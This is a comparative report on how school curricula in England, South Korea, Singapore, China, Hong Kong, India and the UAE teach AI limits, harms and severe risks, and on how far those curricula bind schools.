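# AI risk and safety in national school curricula: a comparison

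## What a school curriculum is and what counts as AI risk in one

A school curriculum is an official plan of what pupils should learn in each subject at each age. Many countries have a single national curriculum, while in the United States each state writes its own. Over the past few years, governments have begun to add artificial intelligence (AI) to these plans. Some of the additions cover risks such as chatbots that give false answers, faked images of classmates, and software that serves some groups of people worse than others. A curriculum may or may not also cover larger dangers, such as AI-assisted weapons or systems that people cannot control.

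Countries differ in what they want pupils to learn about AI risk, which subject covers it and how many hours it gets. They also differ in how strictly schools must follow the official text, so comparing the documents alone can be misleading.

### Who writes curricula, and how far they bind schools

In most countries an education ministry writes the curriculum or hands the job to an agency, as Finland does with its National Agency for Education. Sometimes several bodies share the work, as when Thailand's basic-education office, a science-teaching institute and a science and technology agency produced a five-module AI curriculum, according to *Developing K-12 AI Literacy in Different Countries* (Grover, Ravindran and colleagues, 2025; "K-12" is American shorthand for all of schooling before university). US states publish content standards, which set out what pupils should know or be able to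 do by a given grade, and leave much of the choice of courses and materials to local school districts. In England, independent exam boards such as AQA also write the specifications for particular qualifications.

Ministries can also borrow from two non-binding international documents. The New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers* describes the first, an AI competency framework for students that UNESCO, the UN's education agency, launched in 2024 to guide policy-makers and curriculum developers. Its four core competencies include a human-centred mindset and the ethics of AI. The second is the AI Literacy (AILit) Framework, which the OECD and the European Commission presented in June 2026. It lists 19 competences for primary and secondary pupils and is meant as a "common reference", according to the European Commission's *New AI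 Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*.

Official curriculum documents in England bind schools to different degrees. Schools have a legal duty to teach statutory content, which includes the national curriculum in schools that local authorities maintain. Ordinary guidance is official advice that schools may follow or ignore. *Statutory guidance* falls between the two. Schools must "have regard to" it and need a good reason to depart from something they "should" do, as the Department for Education explains in *Relationships Education, Relationships and Sex Education (RSE) and Health Education* (2025).

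Documents can move between these grades. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Children's wellbeing and schools act* that the government's guidance on restricting mobile phones in schools was non-statutory until a last-minute amendment to a new schools act, and that schools have had to have regard to it since 29 June 2026. Such a change can leave the wording of the advice unchanged but still alter what a head teacher needs in order to set it aside.

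Documents also differ in which schools they reach. More than half of children in England attend academies, state-funded schools outside local-authority control that do not have to follow the national curriculum, according to the Department for Education's *The Children's Wellbeing Bill* (2026). The statutory guidance on relationships, sex and health education does apply to academies, and the revised version came into force on 1 September 2026, the date set in the Department's *RSHE consultation response* (2025). A line about chatbots in the guidance therefore currently reaches more pupils than a line about algorithms in the national curriculum, even though the guidance is the weaker kind of document. This should change, because section 54 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* requires an academy's curriculum to include the national curriculum, but the section is in force so far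 only for specified purposes. The duty will start to matter when the revised curriculum arrives, which the National Governance Association's *From the Commons to the classroom* puts at September 2028.

Textbooks and exams may have less legal force and still matter more in practice. A textbook comes close to being the curriculum where a ministry must approve it before schools may use it. If publishers are free to choose the content, a chapter on AI bias reflects one company's guess about what teachers will buy. Teachers also tend to spend time on what the exam covers, so a subject with no public exam, such as relationships education in England, tends to get less of it. An international test might influence ministries in a similar way. The OECD plans to assess media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its survey of 15-year-olds, and Grover and colleagues expect the AILit Framework to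 inform the test.

### The written and the taught curriculum

The written curriculum is what an official document lists for pupils to learn. The taught curriculum is what teachers actually cover in lessons.

Under England's statutory guidance, pupils should know by the end of secondary school that AI chatbots "can pose risks by creating fake intimacy or offering harmful advice". The Department for Education does not specify a year group or a number of lessons for this item. Each school must publish a policy for the subject, which should state how and when the school will teach the content and who is responsible for it. Schools also have to find materials, such as *Understanding AI* from the PSHE (personal, social, health and economic education) Association, which offers a lesson pack for pupils from about 7 to 16 and a training course for teachers. The association says that the two together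 cover all the relevant requirements. A school that buys the pack might spend several lessons on the item, while another might deal with chatbots in ten minutes of an assembly. Both could say that they had covered it, so the official text does not show how much teaching pupils receive.

### AI limits, AI harms and severe AI risk

Risk content is any curriculum content on what can go wrong with AI. Sorting it into three classes is useful because a curriculum can contain a lot of one class and none of another.

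*AI limits* are the ways AI systems fail or mislead, such as false answers and poor performance on unfamiliar cases. The OECD and European Commission's *Interactive AILit Framework* includes a typical classroom statement, that learners "verify AI-generated outputs for accuracy and relevance by consulting trusted sources". In the corresponding exercise, pupils plan a visit to their home town for a tourist. The teacher gives them AI-generated restaurant recommendations, and they check whether each one is outdated, inaccurate or a "hallucination", meaning that the AI system made it up. Another exercise, which needs no computer, covers unfamiliar cases. Pupils give a classmate, who plays a robot, criteria for sorting pictures of rubbish, then watch what happens when a new picture fits none of them.

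*AI harms* are damage to people from the ordinary use or misuse of AI, including bias, loss of privacy, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) and dependence on chatbots. The English item on fake intimacy is one example. In the same guidance, the Department for Education wants pupils to learn how common deepfakes are, what harm they can do and how to identify them. It also wants pupils to know that keeping or forwarding a sexual image of someone under 18 is a crime even if AI generated it. The OECD and European Commission have older pupils study screenshots of chatbots for features that might be meant to keep users hooked, such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies.

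Limits and harms are hard to separate cleanly. Facial recognition works less well on some groups of people than on others. This failure of the system is a limit, and it leads to a harm when somebody relies on the system and treats a person unfairly as a result. A lesson on the error rates teaches only the limit unless it also covers the real-world impact, as the AILit exercise on facial recognition does.

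*Severe AI risk* is large-scale danger from AI, such as weapons, major cyberattacks or systems that people cannot control. None of the 19 AILit competences mentions any of these, so this sample statement is invented: "Pupils can explain why people might be unable to correct or switch off a very capable AI system." The closest match in the framework is an exercise in which pupils watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm. The exercise assumes that the human *can* override it, an assumption pupils would question in a lesson on loss of control.

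### Teaching about AI and rules for using it

Much of what governments publish on AI and schools sets rules on matters such as which tools a school may buy, what data teachers may enter and whether pupils may use a chatbot for homework. These rules have little to do with what pupils learn. Grover and colleagues reported in 2025 that 31 US states had official guidance or policy on AI in schools, most of it for teachers, with an emphasis on data privacy, ethical use and oversight. They also reported that "at least five" states were piloting classroom curricula on AI. The number of states that teach pupils about AI is therefore probably far lower than 31.

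Thailand's planners distinguish three kinds of AI education more clearly than most: learning *with* AI (using the tools), learning *about* AI (how it works, what it can and cannot do, and the ethics), and *building* AI. Risk content belongs mainly to the second, though a pupil who builds a classifier and sees it fail also learns something about AI's limits.

Many documents mix rules on AI use with curriculum content. The guide to AI literacy for primary schools from Learn Sheffield, an organisation that supports schools in Sheffield, includes a part on the use of generative AI in schools alongside its lesson content. In the AILit Framework, pupils who are deciding which steps of an essay AI could help with also consult their school's rules. A rule counts as curriculum content only where the document also names something for the pupil to know or be able to do, even if following the rule would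 teach the pupil something. For example, a pupil who has to check every chatbot answer against a textbook will soon find out that some of the answers are wrong.

A curriculum that promises "AI literacy" does not necessarily cover AI risk. *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (Gu and Ericson, 2025) reviewed 124 studies, nearly all published between 2020 and mid-2024, and found the term applied to activities as different as kindergarten children playing with social robots and undergraduates practising writing prompts. Some researchers used it to mean technical understanding of AI, others skill in using AI as a tool, and others its effects on society. A ministry could therefore promise AI literacy for every child and deliver only a course in prompting.

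### Where risk content can sit

The subject that carries the content shapes what pupils hear about it.

- **Computing** suits AI limits, since pupils can see how a system learns from data and why gaps in the data lead to errors.
- **Citizenship** suits questions of power and law: who regulates AI, or how recommendation systems on social media might affect the way people vote.
- **Moral education**, a school subject in several Asian countries, frames AI as a matter of fairness, honesty and responsibility.
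- **Health and relationships lessons** take up harms that are close to a teenager's life, and this is where England has put chatbots and deepfakes.
- **Media literacy**, often a strand inside language teaching and not a subject of its own, covers fakes and the checking of sources.
- **A separate AI course** has room for everything, but if it is optional many pupils will never take it.

A curriculum can cover the same topic in more than one place. In the Learn Sheffield plan, for example, pupils study how chatbots work in a computing lesson and later consider whether a chatbot could ever be a true friend.

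The other option is to make AI risk a cross-curricular aim, a goal shared by all subjects. The AILit Framework treats ethics this way. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, gives two reasons: ethical judgement is inseparable from learning with and about AI, and respondents in a consultation of more than 2,000 people saw a need for a flexible classroom resource rather than an additional subject. Both reasons are fair, and the second is hard to dispute when the school week is already full. But no particular teacher has to cover AI risk under this approach, so the history and computing teachers can each assume that the other has dealt with deepfakes.

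### What each kind of evidence can show

Official texts are the best evidence of what a government wants pupils to learn and of how far it binds schools to teach it. They are also the easiest evidence to get, so there is a risk of relying on them too much. The sentence on chatbots in the English text, for example, doesn't show whether a school teaches the topic well or skips it.

In a coding study, researchers compare official curricula by drawing up a list of topics and marking which ones appear in each text. UNESCO's survey of government AI curricula uses a similar method. The findings depend heavily on the list, so a study whose list omits weapons or loss of control will not record them even if the curricula cover them. A study may also mark a topic as "present" whether it gets a single sentence or a six-week unit.

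Timetables can indicate how much teaching time AI risk receives. A course's risk share is the fraction of its hours spent on risk content, so a 30-hour course that spends three hours on bias and deepfakes has a risk share of 10%. The share needs the total hours beside it, because a six-hour elective with a 50% share also spends three hours on risk, and it may reach fewer pupils. Ministries tend to publish hours for whole subjects rather than topics, and the timetable then gives only an upper limit on the time spent on risk. It gives no limit for a cross-curricular aim, which has no timetabled hours of its own.

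Surveys give a closer view of what happens in classrooms, but they usually rely on people's reports of their own work. In Thailand, teachers in pilot programmes covering 47 schools and 2,134 pupils reported that 70% of elementary pupils could explain the AI concepts they had met in class. The teachers were in effect assessing their own lessons, and the "concepts" could have been anything from machine learning to ethics. Grover and colleagues themselves note that Thailand has few tools for measuring AI literacy.

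Inspectors from Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, can observe lessons, and their remit covers key aspects of relationships and health education. But they look at these under broad headings such as pupils' personal development, behaviour and welfare. A school could earn a good report under those headings without an inspector asking whether it had taught the item on chatbots.

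## The official texts of South Korea and Singapore

South Korea and Singapore both teach AI as a technical topic alongside moral or citizenship lessons. They differ most in who gets the technical lessons, since Korea includes AI in a compulsory subject while Singapore offers it as a short module that schools apply for.

### South Korea's 2022 revision

The Korean education ministry issued the current national curriculum, known as the 2022 revision, in December 2022. Schools are adopting it a few grades at a time:

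- **2024:** primary years 1 and 2
- **2025:** primary years 3 and 4, and the first year of middle school and of high school
- **2026:** primary years 5 and 6, and the second year of middle school and of high school
- **2027:** the third year of middle school and of high school

A pupil who started middle school in 2024 therefore spends all three years there on the old curriculum.

The government had economic reasons for adding AI. *인공지능 인재양성 및 재직자 훈련 시스템 구축 방안* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2023), a report on training people for AI work, connects the planned expansion of AI teaching to a national goal of producing a million people with digital skills. But ethics was part of the plan as early as 2020, when the ministry said that AI education under the coming revision would include programming, the basic principles of AI, the use of AI and AI ethics.

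### Informatics, the compulsory subject

South Korea calls school computing informatics (정보). Middle schools teach it as a separate subject, and primary schools teach it as part of practical arts (실과), which also covers technology and home economics. Pupils take practical arts in years 5 and 6, so the new primary material reached classrooms only in March 2026.

AI is new to the middle-school text. Jeong, Kim and Lee (2023), in *Analysis of Primary and Secondary Informatics Curriculum Content Components*, compared the old and new texts against the topics in Computing Curricula 2020, an international guide to university computing degrees. The new middle-school text covers 11 of these topics, and the additions are operating systems and "intelligent systems (AI)". The new primary text covers five, with the basics of computing systems and digital design added. The comparison shows that pupils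 study AI as a technology, but not whether they learn about bias, because the topics were chosen for computing degrees.

Critics faulted the transition from primary to middle school both before and after the ministry finalised the text. Jeong, in *A Critical Analysis of the Draft Proposal of 2022 Revised Practical Arts*, objected that the draft connected poorly with middle-school informatics and left the primary part at 17 hours, despite government promises of more. Han (2023), in *Perception on System of Information Ethics for AI Ethics Teacher Education*, says the revision did increase the hours for software and AI. But the poor connection seems to have remained. Seong and Shin, in *Analysis of Coherence in the Revised Curriculum for Practical Arts*, studied the achievement standards, the Korean term for statements of what pupils should be able to do, and found "a clear disconnect" between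 the two levels and no unified content across them. This matters for risk content because harder ideas depend on earlier ones. A 13-year-old will get more from a lesson on biased training data if a primary teacher has already shown the class how a system learns from examples.

High schools also offer informatics, in five areas: computing systems, data, algorithms and programming, AI, and digital culture. These areas appear in *2022 개정 교육과정에 따른 최소 성취수준 보장지도 자료* (Jeon and Kim, 2025), a guide from Korea's national curriculum institute to helping pupils reach the minimum standard in the subject. The guide's chapter on AI is six pages long, while the chapters on data and on algorithms and programming are 14 pages each. This suggests that AI is one of the subject's smaller parts, though page counts in a guide for struggling pupils are only a rough hint of emphasis. Social questions could come up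 under AI or digital culture, and a teacher who treats AI as a programming topic might leave them all to digital culture.

Textbooks supply much of the detail that the curriculum leaves unspecified. *Strategies for Organizing Information Domain Contents and Developing Textbook* proposes the content, units and digital devices for the informatics part of a practical arts textbook, but warns writers not to depart from the curriculum's guidelines.

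### The AI basics elective

South Korean high schools have been able to offer AI basics (인공지능 기초) since the second half of 2021, before the 2022 revision. An elective in AI mathematics was introduced at the same time. The ministry classes AI basics as a "career elective", a course for pupils whose career plans relate to the subject.

According to a summary by Konkuk University, the revision also came with a credit system, under which high school pupils choose courses to suit their careers and interests and graduate once they have enough credits. This probably helps a keen pupil find a course on AI. It does little for a pupil who plans to study law or nursing and has no reason to pick one, though lawyers and nurses may well have to decide whether to trust an AI system's output. For these pupils, the compulsory lessons in middle school could be their last formal teaching about AI.

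The revision also names digital literacy as a basic skill, alongside language and numeracy, and calls for subjects across the curriculum to develop it. A literature teacher, for example, can meet this aim by having the class make slides.

### Moral education

In South Korea, moral education (도덕) is compulsory from the third year of primary school to the end of middle school, so pupils take it whatever subjects they later choose. Han reports that under the three curricula before the 2022 revision, the units on technology in primary moral education textbooks centred first on internet ethics, then on information and communication ethics, and then on cyber ethics. The 2022 revision includes AI ethics.

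Some older cyber ethics lessons carry over easily to AI ethics. A unit on spreading false rumours online, for example, needs little change to cover deepfakes. Others are harder to adapt, because cyber ethics is mostly about how people treat each other through computers, while AI ethics also covers how AI systems affect people and who is responsible when those systems go wrong.

Lee and Lee, in *A Study on the Link of the Elementary School Moral Curriculum*, drew up a set of AI ethics competencies because they saw no standard curriculum with basic AI literacy that primary schools could readily use. They matched the set to the content and achievement standards of primary moral education, then applied it to the standards of the 2022 revision. Such a match shows that a teacher could teach AI ethics under an existing standard, for example one on fairness, but not that the standard requires it.

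Moral education can also aim to do more than list dangers. *The Evolution of Korean Moral Education for the Age of AI* divides AI-related education into teaching the technology, combining AI with other subjects, and preparing pupils for an age of AI. Any of the three could cover risks, but moral education can contribute most to the third.

"AI ethics" is a loose enough term to cover all three classes of risk. For a survey of teachers, Han wrote sample problems involving social media, AI agents and robots. Three of them sort as follows:

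- **AI limits:** a security robot attacks someone who is not a thief.
- **AI harms:** a criminal uses a faked voice for phone fraud.
- **Severe AI risk:** developers build killer robots.

These examples are Han's, not the ministry's, so they show how far a Korean teacher *might* take the topic. Of the 200 teachers in Han's survey, 64% said they did not know the differences between terms such as internet ethics, cyber ethics and AI ethics, and 6% said they understood them. Two thirds of the sample were primary teachers with a background in AI, and Han recruited largely through graduate programmes in AI and informatics teachers' groups, so Korean teachers as a whole may well be less sure of the terms. When a curriculum adds "AI ethics", some teachers who can't tell it from what they already teach will probably keep teaching the old unit on internet manners under the new name.

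### Singapore's coding and AI modules

Singapore's best-known AI teaching is outside the ordinary school subjects. Code for Fun is a short course in coding and digital making from the education ministry and a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It began in 2014 and reaches more than 50,000 pupils a year, according to the announcement *New “AI for Fun” Modules for Students* (2024) by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI).

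The course was optional at first. In 2019 the government said it would extend the course to Primary 4 to 6 pupils in all primary schools by 2020, according to the parenting site theAsianparent (2019). The Primary 6 outline on Punggol View Primary School's *Code For fun* page gives a ten-hour baseline for all primary schools. Pupils learn computational thinking and write simple code to move a robot. The AI part is an activity booklet for after the programme, so a busy class could easily skip it.

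The official descriptions discuss risk in general terms. The clearest statement is in IMDA's *Code for Fun*, which tells pupils to use technology ethically and adds, "Instead of becoming over-reliant on it, they must carefully examine its impact". Over-reliance on AI is a harm of the same kind as dependence on chatbots. But the sentence is about technology as a whole, so a teacher could follow it by talking about screen time without mentioning AI.

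Another outcome, in IMDA's *Code for Fun for Primary Schools*, is for pupils to discover how technologies such as AI and cybersecurity "are part of, and influence our daily lives". This fits no class of risk, because the influence could be entirely good. A picture on the same page shows two pupils repairing a robot, in which one of them has found spyware. Spyware is a danger to computer systems from people who write malicious software, and the danger would be the same if the robot had no AI.

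At secondary level, the emphasis moves to making things. The ten hours of lessons in IMDA's *Code for Fun for Secondary Schools* focus on designing prototypes with microcontrollers, the small programmable chips in many everyday devices.

AI for Fun, which began in 2025, adds modules of five to ten hours. According to Ang (2024), in *Classes on AI to be offered to all primary & secondary school*, pupils learn what a smart robot is and train one to respond to external signals. As in the AILit exercise on sorting rubbish, pupils could try a signal that the robot was not trained on and watch it fail. Whether they learn anything general from this depends on the teacher, since a class can also just fix the failure as a bug and move on.

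Reports of the launch said that the government would offer the modules to all primary and secondary schools, and IMDA describes them as available to all pupils in government and government-aided schools, but schools have to apply for them. IMDA's *AI for Fun Primary* sets a yearly application window, requires pupils to have completed Code for Fun or something comparable, and lets a school take one or both modules for a year group. IMDA's *AI for Fun Secondary* requires the same prior coding and invites schools that are "keen" to apply. Pupils of the same age at neighbouring schools can therefore have anything from no hours of AI for Fun to the full set.

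### Cyber wellness and computing

Character and Citizenship Education, which includes moral education, is the part of Singapore's provision that every pupil takes. It includes lessons on "cyber wellness", meaning safe and considerate behaviour online. Like the Korean moral units, these lessons developed around internet problems such as cyberbullying and excessive gaming. They suit teaching about AI's harms much better than teaching about its limits, because a lesson on how to treat classmates online can easily cover faked images but has no obvious place for error rates.

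Secondary schools can also offer computing as an examined subject. Like Korea's AI basics course, it is optional, so it reaches the pupils who are already interested.

### What every pupil must take

On paper, the two countries have a similar design: a technical course, a compulsory moral subject, and an elective for enthusiasts. They differ more in what they teach a pupil with no interest in AI. In Korea, this pupil should learn about AI in middle-school informatics and about AI ethics within the same national curriculum. In Singapore, the pupil learns about cyber wellness and probably does some coding at primary school, but whether they take the hands-on AI module depends on the school.

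A pupil who is taught only the citizenship half may learn to distrust a suspicious video without learning why a chatbot invents facts. In Korea, pupils could get the technical teaching without the social side if moral education teachers stay with the older internet topics.

Singapore's arrangement is faster. The government announced AI for Fun in October 2024 and opened it to schools the following year. Korea's ministry issued its text in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the last grades start using it in 2027. Its drafters could not have known how many pupils would soon be using chatbots for homework and company. Korean textbook writers and teachers can cover these uses under broad headings such as AI ethics, but whether pupils learn about them will then depend more on those writers and teachers than on the official text.

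## AI courses in China, Hong Kong, India, the UAE, Brazil and Kenya

South Korea and Singapore leave much of the social side of AI to moral education and citizenship lessons. China, Hong Kong, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) instead name ethics or risk as part of their AI courses, in varying detail. India's new module has a unit on AI errors and fakes, while the UAE government mentions "risks" without naming any. Brazil had no national AI curriculum in late 2025, and Kenya was only preparing to develop one in October 2026.

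### China's two guides

China's education ministry wants AI teaching to be "basically universal" in primary and secondary schools by 2030, according to its *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024). In May 2025 a steering committee of the ministry issued two guides. The General AI Education Guide sets out what pupils should learn about AI, and the *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) covers how schools may use chatbots and similar tools.

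The second guide bars primary pupils from using open-ended content generation on their own and teachers from letting generative AI replace their core teaching, according to People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025). *AI education guidance in elementary and secondary schools* (2025) describes one aim of the two guides as stopping pupils from depending too much on technology. The ban on pupils may well achieve this while they are in primary school, but it doesn't teach them why depending on a chatbot could be a problem, and they will probably get access to one later anyway.

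The General AI Education Guide sets four kinds of goals for each level of schooling. This table condenses the summary in the Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025).

| | Primary | Junior secondary | Senior secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Basic ideas such as speech and image recognition | Basics of machine learning; how data and algorithms interact | Generative AI and its effects on society, including smart cities and national security |
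| **Skills** | Simple tools, visual programming, handling data | Projects on real problems; building simple AI agents | Building simple models; solutions that draw on several subjects |
| **Thinking** | Logical reasoning; comparing AI with human behaviour | Matching technologies to needs; evaluating the results | Connecting technical principles, system design and effects on society |
| **Values** | AI's strategic role; misinformation from generative AI | AI's strategic value; misinformation from generative AI | AI sovereignty; balancing innovation with ethical risks |

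The technical content gets harder as students get older. Young children try out smart devices, 14-year-olds learn how a system uses data, and 17-year-olds build a simple model.

The risk content progresses less clearly. Misinformation is the only specific risk in the summary, and it appears in almost the same words for primary and junior secondary pupils. The committee seems unlikely to want seven-year-olds to assess AI's strategic role in innovation, so the primary entry may be a copying mistake in the Australian summary. In senior secondary school, the focus moves from the pupil to the country and includes "AI sovereignty", which roughly means a country's control over the AI technology it relies on. A lesson on this could cover real dangers, but a teacher could instead spend it explaining why China should build its own models.

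The national guide covers risk mainly as a matter of values, alongside a course in technology, rather than in a unit of its own.

### Beijing's course and the national standards

The national guide leaves many decisions to local governments. In its *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which four other government bodies signed, the Chinese Ministry of Education promises to keep improving the guide and to bring AI fully into local curricula. Local authorities are to write their own guidelines, with objectives, content and class hours for each stage.

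The plan lists forgery and fraud, academic misconduct and leaks of private information as risks, but only in a passage on how the authorities should monitor AI in schools. The passage on what pupils should learn covers only understanding the technology "scientifically" and using it appropriately. An official who reads the plan for curriculum content could therefore miss the risks.

Beijing has gone further than the national guide by making ethics a separate strand of its AI courses at every age. Fengchun Miao, a UNESCO specialist in AI and education, presented the city's course structure in 2026 as a grid of topics for grades 1 to 12 (Miao, *Human-centred AI competency development*). The grid has four strands: the foundations of AI, its applications and technologies, the methods behind it, and "AI Ethics and Societies".

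In the methods strand, children in grades 1 and 2 learn how AI imitates human behaviour. They collect and process data in the later primary years, then move on to algorithms, and finally to machine learning and the design of AI systems. The ethics strand has the same two headings, "AI and humanity" and "AI and societies", from grade 1 to grade 9. In grades 10 to 12, data security and the social impact of AI replace them.

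The ministry wants a "spiraling" system, in which pupils return to the same topics in more depth, and the repeated headings may reflect that. Alternatively, the planners may have worked out the technical strands in more detail. The headings are too broad to show which explanation is right. "AI and humanity" could cover whether people should trust a machine's judgement about a person, or how a camera sees differently from an eye, which is not risk content.

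UNESCO's competency framework for students, which Miao presents alongside the grid, has a clearer progression. Its ethics strand moves from ethical dilemmas and principles to safe and responsible use, and then to "ethics by design", where pupils consider ethics as they create AI. Teachers can tell from these headings what older pupils should be able to do that younger ones can't.

China also has national standards for its computing subjects, which are older than the AI guides. According to Miao's overview, the 2022 standard for grades 1 to 9 includes a module on information privacy and security and another on AI and society. The upper-secondary standard requires a course called "information systems and societies", while AI foundations is one of several modules that pupils choose from. Pupils who don't choose the AI module should therefore still study some of the social questions, though perhaps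 with little about AI.

*北京市全域推进人工智能通识教育* (Huang and Li, 2025) describes the start of Beijing's AI education programme in more than 1,400 schools. The city supplied a first batch of 160 sets of materials, each with a video of about 15 minutes, a teaching guide and activity sheets. In one lesson, fifth-grade pupils made faces at a camera and watched an AI system label them happy, surprised or angry. Their teacher also guided them in using AI safely. Senior pupils at the same school studied the algorithms behind image recognition and tried to make a program that takes attendance by scanning faces.

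Both lessons could easily lead to a discussion of risk. A child can pull an angry face without being angry, so the first lesson can show a limit of the system within seconds. The second raises the question of who should keep pictures of pupils' faces, and for how long. But a class can also finish the attendance program, see that it works and never discuss who keeps the pictures. Huang and Li quote a teacher who was pleased that pupils might get to use their programs on a real "smart campus".

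Beijing lets schools teach AI as a separate course or spread the content across existing subjects such as information technology, science and labour education. Guangdong, a southern province with its own AI curriculum, gives its schools a similar choice. Ethics is probably more likely to be taught in a separate course, because a science teacher has less reason to take on a lesson about AI and humanity than one about data.

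### Hong Kong's junior secondary module

Hong Kong sets its curriculum separately from mainland China. In 2023 its Education Bureau issued a circular on a new AI module for junior secondary schools. The topics include AI basics, computer vision, computer speech and language, virtual reality and robotics. AI ethics is a separate topic, as is the effect of AI on society and the future of work.

According to RTHK's *Ethics matter in junior secondary AI curriculum* (2023), officials emphasised ethics at the time and said that pupils would become aware of ethical issues in the use of AI. But the only specific harm in the circular's list is a possible loss of jobs, under the future of work. The module was only a recommendation, and the bureau "advised" schools to find 10 to 14 hours for it over the three years of junior secondary school.

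In June 2026 the bureau released a blueprint for digital education, which the city's Curriculum Development Council had compiled (*Digital education blueprint set* (2026)). Its slogans are "AI for all schools" and "AI for all students". The bureau's 2026 circular describes the accompanying AI literacy framework as something for schools and teachers "to follow", which is firmer than the 2023 advice. Council member Ray Cheung said the blueprint should standardise previously fragmented teaching and prevent over-reliance on AI (The Standard, *New blueprint to prevent AI over reliance among students* (2026)).

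### Hong Kong's primary topics

The most detailed Hong Kong text is for younger children. The Education Bureau's *人工智能初探* (2026), roughly "a first look at AI", is a set of topics for primary schools to try out before the bureau publishes a full technology curriculum in the 2026–27 school year. It gives each learning point a year group and suggests activities. These are the main points on risk:

- **Primary 2:** the bad effects of relying too much on information technology and AI.
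- **Primary 3:** how to avoid over-reliance, and when it is appropriate to use AI.
- **Primary 4:** recognising AI-generated images, sound and video, with deepfakes as a possible topic; what one should and shouldn't do with AI.
- **Primary 5:** how AI systems collect data, with attention to privacy; how skewed data affects what a system learns.
- **Primary 6:** why AI can give wrong or biased results, and how people can keep control of how they use it.

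Several of the activities are good. In one, Primary 5 pupils collect pictures of animals or objects and train an image classifier on them. They then deliberately collect skewed data, such as pictures of only rare breeds for a classifier meant to recognise cats, retrain it and compare the results. Because they cause the failure themselves, they are much less likely to miss that the data was at fault than pupils in Singapore's robot lessons, who could dismiss a failure as a bug.

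The Primary 4 lesson on fakes also goes beyond a list of tell-tale signs. Teachers show pupils images with odd details and backgrounds that don't fit, but also realistic images that most people could not identify as fakes. The second part should stay useful for longer, because image generators will probably stop making the odd mistakes. A pupil who has learned only to look for those mistakes could end up more confident that a good fake is real.

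The Primary 2 lesson is weaker. Teachers use stories to discuss how over-reliance on AI might make children less able to think, less creative and affect their brain development. The point about brain development is a strong claim to teach seven-year-olds, since there can be little long-term evidence on children who grew up with chatbots.

The order of the topics is also a little strange. Pupils have a supervised "conversation" with an AI system in Primary 2, but "the limits of AI" is not a separate topic until Primary 6. They do test the accuracy of an image recogniser in Primary 4, and the wider AI literacy framework expects children in the first three years to know that AI-generated content can be inaccurate. A teacher who works only from the list of topics could still leave the main discussion of false answers until children are 11 or 12.

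Primary 6 teachers can also raise data bias, hallucination and 人工智能安全, which could mean either "AI safety" or "AI security". The mainland action plan's translators make the same point about 安全, which covers protection from both accidents and deliberate harm. Some teachers will probably read the term as security and teach about passwords. The Hong Kong Education Bureau's separate 2025 framework for national security education in technology subjects treats "AI security" as important for the sustainable development of technology. Like the mainland's goals for senior pupils, the framework emphasises risks to society more than risks to the pupil.

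Hong Kong gives AI risk its own topics in both primary and junior secondary school, and the primary text also includes risk in technical exercises. The bureau's *AI Literacy Learning Framework for Primary and Secondary Schools* (2026) gives examples for other subjects, including history, physical education and citizenship. It calls these "application scenarios", so many are probably about learning with AI and only partly about its dangers.

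### India's module for Classes 9 to 12

India's National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), which develops national curricula and textbooks, released an introductory module on AI and computational thinking in October 2026. It is for pupils in Classes 9 to 12 (mostly aged 14 to 18). *NCERT Introduces 20-Hour AI Module For Classes 9 To 12* (Mehta, 2026) reports that academics from two Indian Institutes of Technology developed it with NCERT staff for pupils with no prior knowledge of AI.

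Two of the five units are mainly about risk. The third unit, "When AI Gets It Wrong", covers misinformation, deepfakes and hallucinations. Pupils examine why a wrong answer can sound convincing and learn a five-step method for checking information before they trust or share it. The fourth unit covers personal data, consent, fairness and digital safety.

The privacy lessons are unusually practical. Pupils read the privacy policies of apps they already use and work out what data each company collects, who it may share the data with and how long it may keep it. They also learn about India's 2023 data protection law. The module warns them not to give AI tools their passwords, one-time passcodes, or Aadhaar (identity) and PAN (tax) numbers. A 15-year-old can act on this warning more readily than on a general instruction to "protect your privacy".

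Risk also comes up in the technical units. In the first, pupils learn about pattern recognition from predictive keyboards and music apps, and are taught that AI often lacks the context a person would have. In the second, they train an image classifier and then try to make it fail, much as pupils in Hong Kong do. This order is sensible because pupils have already seen a system go wrong through its training examples when they reach false answers in the third unit. The last unit, on the responsible use of modern AI tools, returns to what pupils should do themselves.

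The module includes exercises that need neither a computer nor the internet, which should help it reach schools with little equipment. Without computers, lessons on risk probably suffer less than technical lessons, because pupils can analyse a printed chatbot answer or privacy policy but can't train a classifier on paper.

NCERT's module is a short introduction that a school could give to a whole year group, unlike the optional AI subject of the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), a national exam board. The number of pupils the module reaches will depend on how many schools adopt it, and by December 2026 it was less than two months old.

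### The UAE's subject

The UAE is the only one of the six with a dedicated AI curriculum in government schools from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. The government approved it in May 2025 for the following school year. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said that pupils would learn about AI's data, algorithms, applications, risks and ethics (*Sheikh Mohammed announces introduction of AI as curriculum subject in UAE schools*, The National, 2025). The main motive seems to have been economic. The education minister, Al Amiri, calls AI "a national necessity" and connects it to growth in the essay *Reflections on AI and Education* (2025).

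The curriculum has seven areas, according to Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Four cover the technology and its uses: the basic ideas of AI, data and algorithms, working with software, and practical applications of AI. In a fifth, pupils design their own projects. The other two are ethical awareness, and policies and community engagement.

Ethical awareness is a separate area of the curriculum, and regulation might be covered under policies. But "risks" is not a heading, and the UAE government's announcements don't name any, so it is unclear whether pupils learn about deepfakes or biased data.

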